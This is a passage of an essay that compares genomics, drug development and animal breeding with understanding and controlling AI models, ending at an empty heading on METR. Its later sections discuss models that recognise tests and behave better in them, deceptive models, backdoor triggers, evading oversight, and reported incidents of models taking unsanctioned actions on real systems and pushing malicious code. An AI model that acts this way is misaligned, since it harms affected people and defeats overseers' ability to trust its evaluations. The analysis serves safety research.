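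In September 2012 ENCODE, an international project to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, announced that it could assign a biochemical function to 80% of the genome. The researchers had analysed 1,640 data sets from experiments on 147 types of cell, according to *Genomic and Epigenomic Insights into Nutrition and Brain Disorders*. They counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it took part in at least one biochemical event, such as being copied into RNA, in at least one type of cell.

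Dan Graur and colleagues replied in 2013 that this standard was far too loose. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping. If a stretch of DNA has a function in this sense, some mutations in it should be harmful, and selection should tend to remove them. Less than 10% of the genome showed signs of such selection. If ENCODE was right, they argued, about 70% of the genome would have functions that no mutation could damage.

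*On causal roles and selected effects* (2017) points out that about half of human DNA is there because it spreads by copying itself to new places in the genome, even if most of it does nothing for the person who carries it. Such DNA can still be biochemically active.

Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, defended ENCODE. They argued that estimates of how much of the genome selection has preserved are circular, because they use old self-copying DNA as the standard of comparison, on the assumption that it is useless. They also said that DNA that regulates genes can change more than protein-coding DNA without losing its function. These are good reasons to think Graur's figure may be too low, but they don't show that all biochemical activity is useful, since cells copy some DNA into RNA by accident.

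| What counts as functional | Share of the human genome |
|---|---|
| Taking part in any measured biochemical event in any tested cell type | About 80% |
| Showing signs that selection removes harmful mutations | Less than 10% |
| Coding for protein | About 2% |

All three figures can be correct, just as 90% and 0.01% can both be correct for how much of a language model people understand. ENCODE's standard is like calling a neuron functional because it reliably responds to something. The transistors whose switching varied with the brightness of a game's pixels would meet that standard. Graur's standard is closer to calling a neuron functional only if the output gets worse without it. AI researchers can test this directly by switching the neuron off, while biologists usually have to infer whether a stretch of DNA is functional from the traces that evolution leaves in it.

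### Height and missing heritability

Biologists may know that a piece of DNA matters without knowing how. Height is the best-studied example. Its heritability, the share of the variation in a population that comes from genetic differences, is about 80% according to twin studies. In 2010, researchers compared the DNA of more than 180,000 people and linked 180 places in the genome to height, but these explained only about 10% of the variation, according to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*. Geneticists call this kind of gap missing heritability.

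Most of it came from variants (places where people's DNA differs) whose effects were too small to detect one at a time. In 2022 the same group of researchers, using data from 5.4 million people, reported 12,111 variants linked to height, which together explained about 40% of the variation among people of European ancestry. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (2026) estimated that all variants together, including undetected ones, account for 74%, close to the figure from twins. Rare and low-frequency variants contributed about a ninth of this, all of it from DNA near common variants already linked to height.

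Researchers predict a person's height by adding up the effects of the variants:

score = b1 × n1 + b2 × n2 + b3 × n3 + …

Here n is the number of copies of a variant the person has (0, 1 or 2), and b is its estimated effect. The score, like a linear probe, is a single weighted sum fitted to data. Suppose the heights of a group of men have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres. A score that explains 40% of the variation leaves a typical error of 7 × √0.6, or about 5.4 centimetres. If every variant's effect were known exactly, the score would explain 74% of the variation, and the typical error would fall to about 3.6 centimetres.

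So the score is useful for prediction, but it reveals little about how anyone grows. People inherit DNA in long blocks, so a variant linked to height may have no effect on it and just be near one that does. *Refining fine-mapping* (2025) notes that linked variants can come in clumps of hundreds. Most are outside the protein-coding parts of genes, so researchers also have to find out which gene they affect, in which tissue and at what age. Not knowing the mechanism also makes the predictions less reliable. The 2022 score explained only about 10–20% of the variation in people of other ancestries, partly because different variants tend to occur together in different populations.

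### Neural networks that read DNA

Biologists increasingly use neural networks to predict what a change in DNA will do. AlphaGenome, a model from Google DeepMind, takes in a million letters of DNA and predicts the results of thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how much RNA a given tissue makes from each gene. To assess a mutation, researchers run the model on the DNA sequence with and without the mutation and compare the predictions. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model matched or beat the best earlier models in 25 of 26 tests of this kind.

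In one test, AlphaGenome and the earlier model Borzoi had to predict whether a variant makes a gene more or less active. With a confidence cutoff set so that 90% of the remaining predictions were right, AlphaGenome covered 41% of the variants and Borzoi covered 19%.

AlphaGenome can also help researchers find a mechanism. Some patients with leukaemia have a mutation 7,500 letters away from a cancer gene called *TAL1*. The model correctly predicted that the mutation makes the gene more active. The researchers then changed each nearby letter in turn and compared the predictions. The comparison showed that the mutation creates a place where a protein called MYB can attach, as laboratory work had already found. It also pointed to a second important place nearby, whose role nobody knows. The model still has trouble with enhancers more than 100,000 letters from a gene and with differences between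 tissues, and it doesn't predict traits such as height.

The Arc Institute in California released Evo 2 in 2025. The model was trained to predict the next letter in trillions of letters of DNA from all kinds of organisms. Researchers have used it to distinguish harmful from harmless mutations in *BRCA1*, a gene linked to breast cancer. Later that year, researchers used Evo models to write complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of about 300 candidates worked. The virus has only about a hundredth as much DNA as JCVI-syn3.0, so this was a much easier task than the one at which the Venter team's first design failed. But it shows that a model can produce working genomes even though no one can state the rules it follows.

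Genomic models such as Evo 2 take the entire sequence as input, and researchers have all of their weights, but their predictions still need explaining. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on Evo 2 and found features that correspond to known parts of genes and proteins. Biologists could recognise these features because they had already named the parts.

### Treatments for one gene at a time

In 2016 Craig Venter said it was "vastly premature" to talk about editing the human genome when a third of the smallest genome was still unexplained, GeekWire reported. In 2023, regulators in Britain and the United States approved the first treatment based on CRISPR gene editing, for sickle-cell disease. Biologists understood the part of the genome relevant to the treatment, though they still hadn't explained the rest.

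People with sickle-cell disease have a fault in the adult form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Fetuses use a different form, which the body largely stops making after birth. In 2007 and 2008, studies like those on height found that variants in a gene called *BCL11A* were associated with how much fetal haemoglobin adults still make. Experiments then showed that this gene helps switch off fetal haemoglobin. The treatment disables an enhancer of *BCL11A* in a patient's blood-forming cells, so they make the fetal form again.

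Other successes took longer. Researchers found the gene behind cystic fibrosis in 1989, but the first drug to improve the function of the faulty protein reached patients in 2012. Sequencing has also helped doctors diagnose many rare diseases. In a pilot for England's 100,000 Genomes Project, about a quarter of the patients received a diagnosis. Genomics has delivered part of what Clinton promised, mostly for diseases in which one gene has a large effect.

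Researchers could make much faster progress with neural networks than biologists have made with the 149 genes. Hutchison and colleagues needed up to three weeks just to build a new version of their genome, while an AI researcher can switch off a unit and restore it within seconds. Biologists also have to discover which molecules in a cell affect one another, whereas a network's weights specify every connection. The slow progress on the genes is therefore weak evidence that networks will take as long to understand.

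Biologists have some advantages that AI researchers lack. They broadly agree on units such as genes and codons, so they could list the 473 genes in JCVI-syn3.0 that needed explaining. AI researchers still disagree about whether to list neurons, features or something else. Biologists can also learn from other species, because species share many genes, and much of the progress on JCVI-syn3.0 came from such comparisons. Some parts, such as induction heads, recur across neural networks, but researchers have identified far fewer of these than biologists have shared genes.

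The treatment of sickle-cell disease is an encouraging precedent for AI safety because it suggests that people could find and disable the mechanism behind one dangerous behaviour without explaining the whole model. But doctors had known the symptoms for more than a century before the treatment existed, so researchers knew what they were trying to explain. A model with a hidden aim might show no sign of it until it was too late to prevent harm.

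## Control without a known mechanism in medicine and breeding

Doctors have used some drugs successfully for decades without knowing how they work, and farmers bred better animals long before anyone knew about genes. These are the best precedents for Belrose and Pope's claim that people can control a neural network without understanding it. Such control has also failed unexpectedly, and the failures help show what it depends on.

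### Lithium

In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium calmed patients with mania, the periods of extreme energy in bipolar disorder. He thought uric acid was involved in mania, and had found that lithium urate seemed to sedate guinea pigs, according to *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025). *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* (Belmaker, 2025) suggests that this could be considered "a comedy of errors". Cade's theory was wrong, and the injections may have quietened the animals by giving them painful ulcers, but his dozen or so patients improved.

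Too much lithium is poisonous. Cardiologists once recommended it as a salt substitute for people with heart failure, which led to a wave of deaths. Lithium became a practical treatment for bipolar disorder after a new technique made it easy to measure its level in the blood. The Danish psychiatrist Mogens Schou found by experiment that it was safe within a certain range of blood levels, and he didn't need to know what it did in the brain. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for bipolar disorder in 1970.

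Researchers have since proposed many mechanisms. In one theory, lithium blocks an enzyme that cells need to recycle inositol, a substance they use to relay signals. If so, another drug that blocks the same enzyme should have similar effects, but when Belmaker's laboratory tested one, ebselen, it failed to reproduce lithium's effects in key animal experiments. A second theory is that lithium acts by blocking GSK-3β, an enzyme with many roles in the cell. *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens* calls this one of lithium's key mechanisms, but Belmaker objects that it happens only at or above the top of the dose range doctors use. He also points out that each generation of researchers has found lithium acting on whatever system was fashionable to study at the time. So researchers know many of lithium's effects on cells, but they haven't established which ones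 help patients.

Because lithium's mechanism is unknown, doctors have no laboratory test to predict who will respond to it, and chemists have no principled way to design a better version.

### General anaesthetics

The American dentist William Morton used ether successfully as an anaesthetic in 1846. More than 300 million patients a year now receive a general anaesthetic, according to *Windows to Consciousness*.

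Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton noticed that anaesthetics are more potent the more easily they dissolve in fat, which suggested they act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Researchers now focus on proteins in those membranes, including GABA-A receptors, which quieten neurons, and NMDA receptors, which excite them. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* notes that it is still unclear which of these targets matter most.

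Researchers also disagree about where in the brain anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. The usual view is that they suppress activity everywhere until the cortex can no longer sustain experience. *From molecule to oblivion* (Baron and Devor, 2023) argues that many anaesthetics work mainly through a small area of the brainstem. Tiny injections there, and nowhere else, quickly make animals unconscious, and animals with damage to this area are relatively insensitive to the drugs.

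Anaesthetists can use a drug safely without knowing how it works. They watch the patient's breathing and heartbeat, adjust the dose and let the drug wear off. Ether's effect was also clear without a large trial, because patients lay still during surgery that would otherwise have made them scream. It is much harder to tell whether lithium works, since episodes of mania end without treatment and may not return for years.

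### How a trial can replace a mechanism

If doctors choose who gets a drug, those patients may differ from the rest, for example by being less ill. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo or another treatment. The groups then differ only by chance in everything else that affects the outcome, including causes nobody has thought of. If the difference in outcomes is too large to be a coincidence, the drug probably caused it, even if nobody knows how. In a blinded trial, patients and doctors don't know who is getting which treatment, so their expectations can't favour the drug.

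Suppose 40% of patients on a placebo relapse and 30% of those on the drug do, with n patients in each group. The standard error of this 10-point difference is

√(0.4 × 0.6/n + 0.3 × 0.7/n)

With 100 patients per group, the standard error is 6.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from −3 to 23 points, so the drug might be useless. With 1,000 per group, the interval is 6 to 14 points, which is good evidence of a benefit. The calculation uses only counts of patients.

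The trial doesn't show which patients the drug will help, or how it affects people unlike the participants. It also doesn't reveal harms that nobody recorded.

US law has required substantial evidence that new drugs work since 1962, according to an FDA historian interviewed in FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Companies don't have to explain how a drug works. If a drug's mode of action was unknown, the Code of Federal Regulations (1997) required its label to say so. The FDA has traditionally asked for two convincing trials, but its leaders signalled in February 2026 that one trial with confirmatory evidence would become the default, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

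Knowing the mechanism matters more when a disease is too rare for a randomised trial. The FDA proposed guidance for such cases in the same month. Developers of treatments tailored to a patient's genes would have to identify the abnormality causing the disease and show that the treatment targets it directly or acts close to it, according to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026). Regulators, who can accept trial results without knowing how a treatment works, are therefore also willing to let knowledge of the mechanism partly replace trials.

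### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders measure a trait, mate the best animals and repeat. They can predict the result with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S is how far the selected parents exceed their generation's average, and R, the response, is how far their offspring exceed that same average. The heritability, h², here counts only the genetic effects that parents pass on directly. If the heritability is 0.4 and the parents exceed the average by 10 units, the offspring should exceed it by about 4. The other 6 units came from things the offspring don't inherit, such as good feed or luck.

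*The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits*, a Korean study of Holstein cattle, reported a heritability of 0.28 for milk yield after a cow's first calving. Parents with a 1,000-kilogram advantage in this yield would have daughters that gave about 280 kilograms more than average. Bulls give no milk, so breeders used to judge a bull by his daughters' yields, which took years.

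#### Selecting on DNA markers

Genomic selection lets breeders judge a bull soon after birth. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022) describes the American system, which began official evaluations in 2009. The system uses 78,964 markers, which are places where one letter of DNA varies between animals. Researchers use the records of many cattle to estimate how each marker is associated with milk yield, health and other traits. They then add up the effects of a calf's markers, much as geneticists do to predict a person's height, and combine the total with information from the calf's relatives.

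Breeders don't need to know what any of the markers do. Like the variants linked to height, many are probably just close to the DNA that affects the trait. Genetic shuffling in each generation separates some markers from that DNA, so researchers have to keep re-estimating the markers' effects from new data.

The main benefit of genomic selection is speed. Before it was introduced, the average American sire was about seven years old when his offspring were born, and this later fell to less than two and a half, according to *Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds*. If a trait improves by 4 units per generation, it improves by 0.6 units a year when generations last seven years and by 1.6 when they last two and a half. The real improvement is smaller because predictions from DNA are less accurate than records of many daughters, and because cows' generations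 shortened less.

American breeders rank bulls by net merit, an estimate of the lifetime profit their daughters will bring. Among Holstein bulls on the market, net merit rose by an average of $13 a year in 2000–2004, $40 in 2005–2009 and $85 after genomic selection arrived. Progress was already accelerating, so the new method may not account for the whole increase. But the pattern was similar in France, where yearly genetic gains rose by 33–71% in three breeds (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019, *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*).

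### What breeders changed by accident

Selecting for one trait can change others. Some pieces of DNA affect two traits, and pieces that lie close together tend to pass to the offspring together. The expected change in a second trait is

change in second trait = b × R

where b is the average difference in the second trait that goes with each unit of inherited difference in the first. If b is −0.5, the response of 4 units in the earlier example comes with a loss of 2 units in the second trait. Breeders who never measure the second trait won't know b, or notice the loss until it causes trouble.

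This happened to dairy cows. Between 1964 and 2004, annual milk yield per American Holstein rose by 79%, but by the end cows took about 30 days longer to conceive. Breeders had assumed that better management would make up for any loss of fertility, an assumption that *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* calls "in hindsight, not true". American evaluations didn't include cows' fertility until 2003.

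Fertility in Holstein cows might have declined because breeders selected for milk, or simply because nobody selected for fertility. *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows* found genetic correlations between milk and fertility that were too small to distinguish from zero. But the University of Minnesota had kept a herd without selection since 1964, alongside a herd that it selected for milk. In *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) report that fertility fell only in the selected herd, although both lived under the same conditions. A lack of selection for fertility can't explain this difference, because nobody selected either herd for fertility.

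Meat chickens have changed even more. A commercial chicken of 2001 weighed about 2.67 kilograms at 42 days old, compared with 0.54 kilograms for a 1957 breed (Kościów, Lisiecka and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska, 2026, *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*). Of 51,000 birds assessed at an average age of 40 days, 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could barely walk (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008, *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*).

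Fast-growing chickens also have more heart problems. According to *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers*, estimates from about 25 years ago found disturbed heart rhythms in 17–35% of them, compared with less than 1% of slow-growing breeds. Feeding the fast-growing birds less, to slow their growth, cut the figure to below 2%. This suggests that the speed of growth, and not just something else in their genes, was a large part of the cause.

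Selection doesn't always cause such side effects. *Effects of selection for fast growth on survival rate during grow-out phase* found almost no effect on survival when breeders selected giant freshwater prawns for growth. Breeders can also repair some of the damage. Lisiecka, Kościów and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska (2026) report in *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* that leg health in several commercial lines of chicken improved over 25 years once breeders selected for it. CDCB's *2025 Genetic Base Change* (2025) shows more mixed results for cows. Holsteins born in 2020 had slightly worse genes for daughters' pregnancy rate than those born in 2015, but better ones for conception rate. In each case breeders could act without finding the mechanism, but they first had to measure the problem.

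### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness. It relieved nausea but also caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Two doctors, one in Germany and one in Australia, confirmed the cause only in 1961.

Even a large, well-run trial of thalidomide as a sedative could have missed the harm it does to embryos. The drug causes this harm only between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation, so researchers would have had to include women at that stage of pregnancy and follow them until they gave birth. *Thalidomide-Revisited* states that only tests on rodents had supported the drug's safety, though Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, notes that people still dispute exactly what testing took place. Mice are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits, monkeys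 and humans.

Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for reliable evidence of its safety. She was worried about reports of nerve damage in adults and possible effects in pregnancy. She couldn't have known the mechanism, since researchers didn't identify cereblon, a main protein that thalidomide acts on, until 2010. Drug testing afterwards became broader and used several animal species, and Vargesson writes that there has been no repeat of the disaster. Doctors now use thalidomide to treat a blood cancer and complications of leprosy, with precautions to keep pregnant women from taking it.

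### Applying the lessons to AI models

Control without understanding has worked best when people could measure the result they wanted, run many trials, use the product in much the same way they had tested it, and recover from failures. It also helps if the subject doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. AI models meet some of these conditions better than patients or cows do, and others much worse.

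Farmers can weigh milk and developers can check whether a program runs, but honesty is harder to measure. Google's training accident showed that a model can score better on a proxy while its behaviour gets worse. Developers, like breeders, can add a test for any fault they notice, and they can do it in days instead of generations. But cows' fertility declined visibly for about 40 years before American evaluations included it, and a model's faults may be harder to see than infertility in a cow.

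The optimist's strongest argument is that models are easier to test than drugs. Medical researchers need randomisation because they can't give one patient both the drug and the placebo in exactly the same circumstances. Developers can run a model with and without an intervention in identical circumstances, and each run costs little. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction, researchers can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 1 in 1,000. With 3 million independent runs of a model and no failures, that limit falls to about 1 in a million. At that rate, a model that handles a billion requests a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. This is tolerable if the failures are wrong recipes, but not if they help someone make a biological weapon.

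That calculation also assumes the runs are a fair sample of how the model will be used. Lithium was dangerous when people used it as a salt substitute, without the blood tests that make it safe for psychiatric patients, and thalidomide was dangerous at a stage of pregnancy that nobody had studied. Developers can sample real requests from users, so their tests can match actual use more closely than most drug trials do. The match becomes weaker when people give a model new tools or more authority.

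When a drug proves harmful, regulators can take it off the market. After countries withdrew thalidomide, the birth defects it caused stopped appearing, though the children it had already injured could not be cured. A company can withdraw a faulty model from its own service even faster, but it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded. A pessimist such as Soares would add that nobody could withdraw an AI that had already overpowered the people in charge of it.

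Cows don't know which traits breeders are measuring, and patients in a blinded trial can't tell the drug from the placebo. But some AI models can recognise tests and behave better in them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations, recognises 90% of tests, and never misbehaves when it recognises one. Developers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate, and more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in that figure without correcting it.

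The remedy in medicine would be better blinding. AI developers can approximate this by replaying real requests or, as Anthropic did, by suppressing the activations connected with recognising a test. This should work well for everyday faults, because developers have plenty of real cases to compare with the tests. For a rare attempt to escape human control, they may have no real case to replay and would have to rely on imitations, which Soares expects a capable AI to recognise.

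## How much understanding a safety assurance needs

An assurance is evidence and argument strong enough to justify relying on a system where failure would be costly. How well a developer has to understand a model depends on what the assurance claims. Suppose a company wants to let a coding agent change its software without a person approving each change. It might ask for any of these claims, which run from the least demanding to the most:

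| Claim | What someone has to know |
|---|---|
| Why the agent deleted a certain file | The main steps behind one output |
| Whether a known warning sign is present, such as activity connected with recognising a test | Where the model represents one thing, chosen beforehand |
| Whether auditors can find a fault that colleagues planted | How to search a whole model without being told what to look for |
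| That the agent doesn't plan sabotage in ordinary use | What drives its behaviour on the kinds of input it usually gets |
| That no input would make it plan sabotage | What it would do on every input, including ones nobody can produce |
| That all this is true of a more capable successor | Which facts about the model would survive further training |

The order roughly follows a list of eight goals in Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, distinguishes best-case transparency, where researchers pick a part of the model and explain what it does, from worst-case transparency, where they have to determine whether something exists anywhere in the model. Explaining the deleted file is a best-case task, while ruling out sabotage is a worst-case task that a single unexplained part can prevent researchers from completing.

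Hubinger's harder goals add two complications. Developers may train a model on what a tool reports, and the tool then has to stay accurate despite that training. The model may also be deceptive, by which he means that it behaves well to get through training. He expects deception to be the harder problem. Gradient descent has direct access to the weights, but it moves in small steps that researchers might learn to follow, while a deceptive model could be a capable planner. Such a model could resolve to behave well until something very strange happened, without needing to know how its own activations work.

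A tool that works only on honest models can't certify a model unless somebody already knows that the model is honest. Hubinger suggests looking instead for a precursor, something simpler that deception requires, such as planning far ahead. If training could reliably keep the precursor out, nobody would have to detect deception itself. This works only if deception does require the precursor, and his example doesn't suit the coding agent, which has to plan ahead to be useful on a task that takes a whole day.

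### What clean tests can establish

If a model fails at a rate p and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run one time in twenty. For small p the answer is

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 100,000 clean tests, a developer can be 95% confident that the model fails fewer than 3 times in 100,000 uses. Over a billion uses, that allows up to 30,000 failures. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean tests.

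The formula also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the uses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes evaluations in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems after being told, wrongly, that they were in a simulation. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents, or 1 in 47,000. Anthropic then found a fourth among transcripts that the scan had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. It found no others as serious, so the rate across the wider search was four in 481 million, or about 1 in 120 million.

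The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a very different rate when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The three figures come from different models and settings, so they don't estimate the same rate. Still, someone who knew only the figure of 1 in 120 million would not have expected 9 in 43.

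The bound is even weaker for a model that recognises tests. If the coding agent recognises 90% of them, only the other 10,000 are evidence about how it behaves outside tests, and the limit rises to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit. The developer usually doesn't know what share the agent recognises. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of the evaluation.

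Testers can't produce some of the inputs that could make a model misbehave. In a standard example, a model behaves well until it is given the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but testers can't supply them.

Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) argues that behavioural tests are probably good enough for judging capabilities but not, on their own, for judging alignment. Developers can fine-tune a model on a difficult task, which will push it towards its full ability even if it had been underperforming deliberately. But if a model is pretending to be well behaved, it already gets the highest score, so fine-tuning has nothing to correct. Showing that an agent couldn't carry out a sabotage therefore takes less understanding than showing that it wouldn't.

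### Examining the developer instead of the model

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Hubinger proposed testing how well developers understand their models. A developer would have to show that it knew what sort of model it had produced and why, and the standard would rise with the model's capabilities. He argued partly that catching a deceptive model requires outwitting it, while preventing deception may not. He also feared that regulators would define "safe" by outside behavioural testing, leaving companies little reason to do anything harder.

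The difficulty is how anyone would prove that they understand a model. Hubinger wanted a standard that didn't favour one research method and that would catch dangerous failures, and he found faults in each candidate:

- Causal scrubbing replaces the activations that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the behaviour survives. An explanation that calls the entire model relevant would pass without explaining anything.
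- Auditing games, in which investigators look for a planted fault, measure the investigators' tools. They don't measure how well anyone understands a particular model.
- Developers could predict how a model will behave in new situations. But they might do this by training a similar model and watching it, and success on the situations they can test may not carry over to the ones that matter.

In the comments, Hubinger added two more ideas. A developer might show that it can remove a fault purely by deleting training data, which would be good evidence that it knows which data taught the model what. This would be very expensive with a large model. Alternatively, developers might have to explain every serious failure after it happens. This is more practical, and Anthropic's assessments of the cybersecurity incidents are attempts at something like it, but it works only while failures are recoverable,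 as he acknowledged.

### Proofs that depend on an explanation

Mathematical proof can be used to measure understanding, and an empty explanation can't pass that test. The nine-number network is easy to extend from two inputs to 30. In the larger version, h1 is the number of inputs that are on, h2 is that number minus one (or zero if none are on), the output is still h1 − 2·h2, and anything above 0.5 counts as a "yes". The answer is still "yes" if exactly one input is on and "no" otherwise.

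Proving this by running every input takes about a billion runs. But someone who notices that every weight into h1 and h2 equals 1 can see that only the count matters and check just 31 cases, which makes the proof about 35 million times shorter.

Training rarely produces such tidy weights. Suppose each weight into the hidden units could be off by up to 0.1. With two inputs on, the worst combination of errors gives an output of 0.6, so the short proof no longer covers the 435 cases with two inputs on, though it still covers all the others. A longer proof could give a stronger guarantee by running the network on each of those 435 cases separately.

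Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues studied this trade-off in 2024, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 16.8 million possible inputs. They devised 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tried them on networks trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful explanation gave a stronger guarantee. The explanation that defeats causal scrubbing, "everything is relevant", would leave the prover to check all 16.8 million cases.

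Small, patternless errors that no explanation covered held the proofs back. A prover has to allow for all of them pushing the answer in the same wrong direction, and these allowances accumulate from one part of the network to the next. Later that year, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues, including Gross, extended the approach to the hidden layer of networks that use the Pizza method of clock arithmetic. They found that each neuron there in effect contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve.

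Nobody has a useful proof of this kind for a large language model, partly because of the model's size. Another reason is that a proof needs an exact statement of what it proves, and "doesn't plan sabotage" is much harder to state exactly than "picks the largest number".

### Estimating what is too rare to see

In the 30-input network, the errors are unlikely to all push the same way. If they were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in their range, an input with two ones would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of failing. Fewer than one of the 435 such inputs would be expected to fail, but the short proof has to allow for all 435 failing.

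The Alignment Research Center, where Jacob Hilton works, hopes to get estimates like this for real models. It treats whatever nobody has explained as random until someone finds a pattern in it. This is far less strict than proof, so it might work for larger networks. But a hidden backdoor is a pattern, so the assumption of randomness is least safe in the case that matters most. The reliability of such an estimate therefore depends on how well people have searched for patterns.

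In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Hilton tested some simple methods for estimating how often small transformers would produce a certain token when that was too rare to measure by ordinary sampling. One kind, importance sampling, looks for inputs that lead to the rare output, tries them more often than they would naturally occur, and corrects for the difference. Suppose an output needs a word that turns up in one input in a million. A researcher puts the word into half of 100 test inputs and sees the output 30 times. The word was 500,000 times as common as usual, so the researcher divides 30 in 100 by 500,000 and gets an estimate of 6 in 10 million. With ordinary sampling, the researcher would need more than a million runs to expect one case.

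The other kind of method doesn't need an example of the rare output. It fits a curve to the amounts by which the token's score usually falls short of the winning score, then uses the curve to estimate how often the shortfall should reach zero. If the shortfalls follow a bell curve whose average is five standard deviations from zero, the token should win about 3 times in 10 million.

Both kinds of method beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than the other. This is slightly discouraging for safety, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the behaviour, and no practical search would find them if only the factors of RSA-2048 triggered it.

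The centre has since adopted a test of progress, which Eric Neyman described in late 2025: an estimate worked out from a network's weights should be at least as accurate as one from random sampling that uses the same amount of computing. The centre is still far from meeting this standard. In early 2026 Hilton described a collection of tiny trained networks. The largest one that the centre's researchers believed they fully understood had 32 parameters, and they had not yet managed to understand one with 432.

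### What Anthropic's assurances rest on

Companies that release models can't wait for such methods, so they base their assurances on other grounds. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the possible arguments by what they rely on. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. (A fourth kind of argument, for much more powerful AI, relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers.) Arguing that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe requires the least understanding of its internals, and arguing that it is trustworthy requires the most.

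Anthropic has used all three. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the company's models would act on their own and bring about a catastrophe at very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 separately claimed that the model could not undermine the tests of its own alignment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. For its next major model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the risk very low but higher than before, and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards.

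The rating rose from "very low" to "low" in August, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month mainly covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. None of the report's eight main claims about misalignment is that anyone has explained how the models work.

The claim that does the most work is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get round the company's oversight without leaving evidence. If that is right, the absence of evidence for a dangerous motive counts for a lot. Anthropic then argues that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, for four reasons:

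| Claim | Evidence | Anthropic's verdict on hidden, pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| 3.2 | Attempts to create misaligned models on purpose | Somewhat unlikely |
| 3.3 | The training these particular models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| 3.4 | The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

Evidence from inside a model can help support Claim 3.4. Anthropic argues that it has stress-tested its assessment, that the assessment holds up even if models recognise tests, that training is unlikely to have taught the models merely to pass it, and that misalignment had many chances to appear. Internal tools can support the second point, as they did when Anthropic suppressed test awareness in Sonnet 4.5. They make a behavioural result more believable, but the behavioural test is still needed.

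No single line of evidence in the table supports a verdict stronger than "unlikely", yet the overall verdict is "very unlikely". Combining the evidence is sound if the separate lines would fail for different reasons. Suppose a badly misaligned model would get past each of the four 30% of the time. If they were independent, it would get past all four less than 1% of the time. But if there were a 10% chance that the model could hide well enough to defeat all four together, the figure would be about 11%. The overall verdict therefore depends heavily on the claim about covert capabilities. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that these capabilities may be stronger, and test awareness more common, than it believes.

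### METR's reviews

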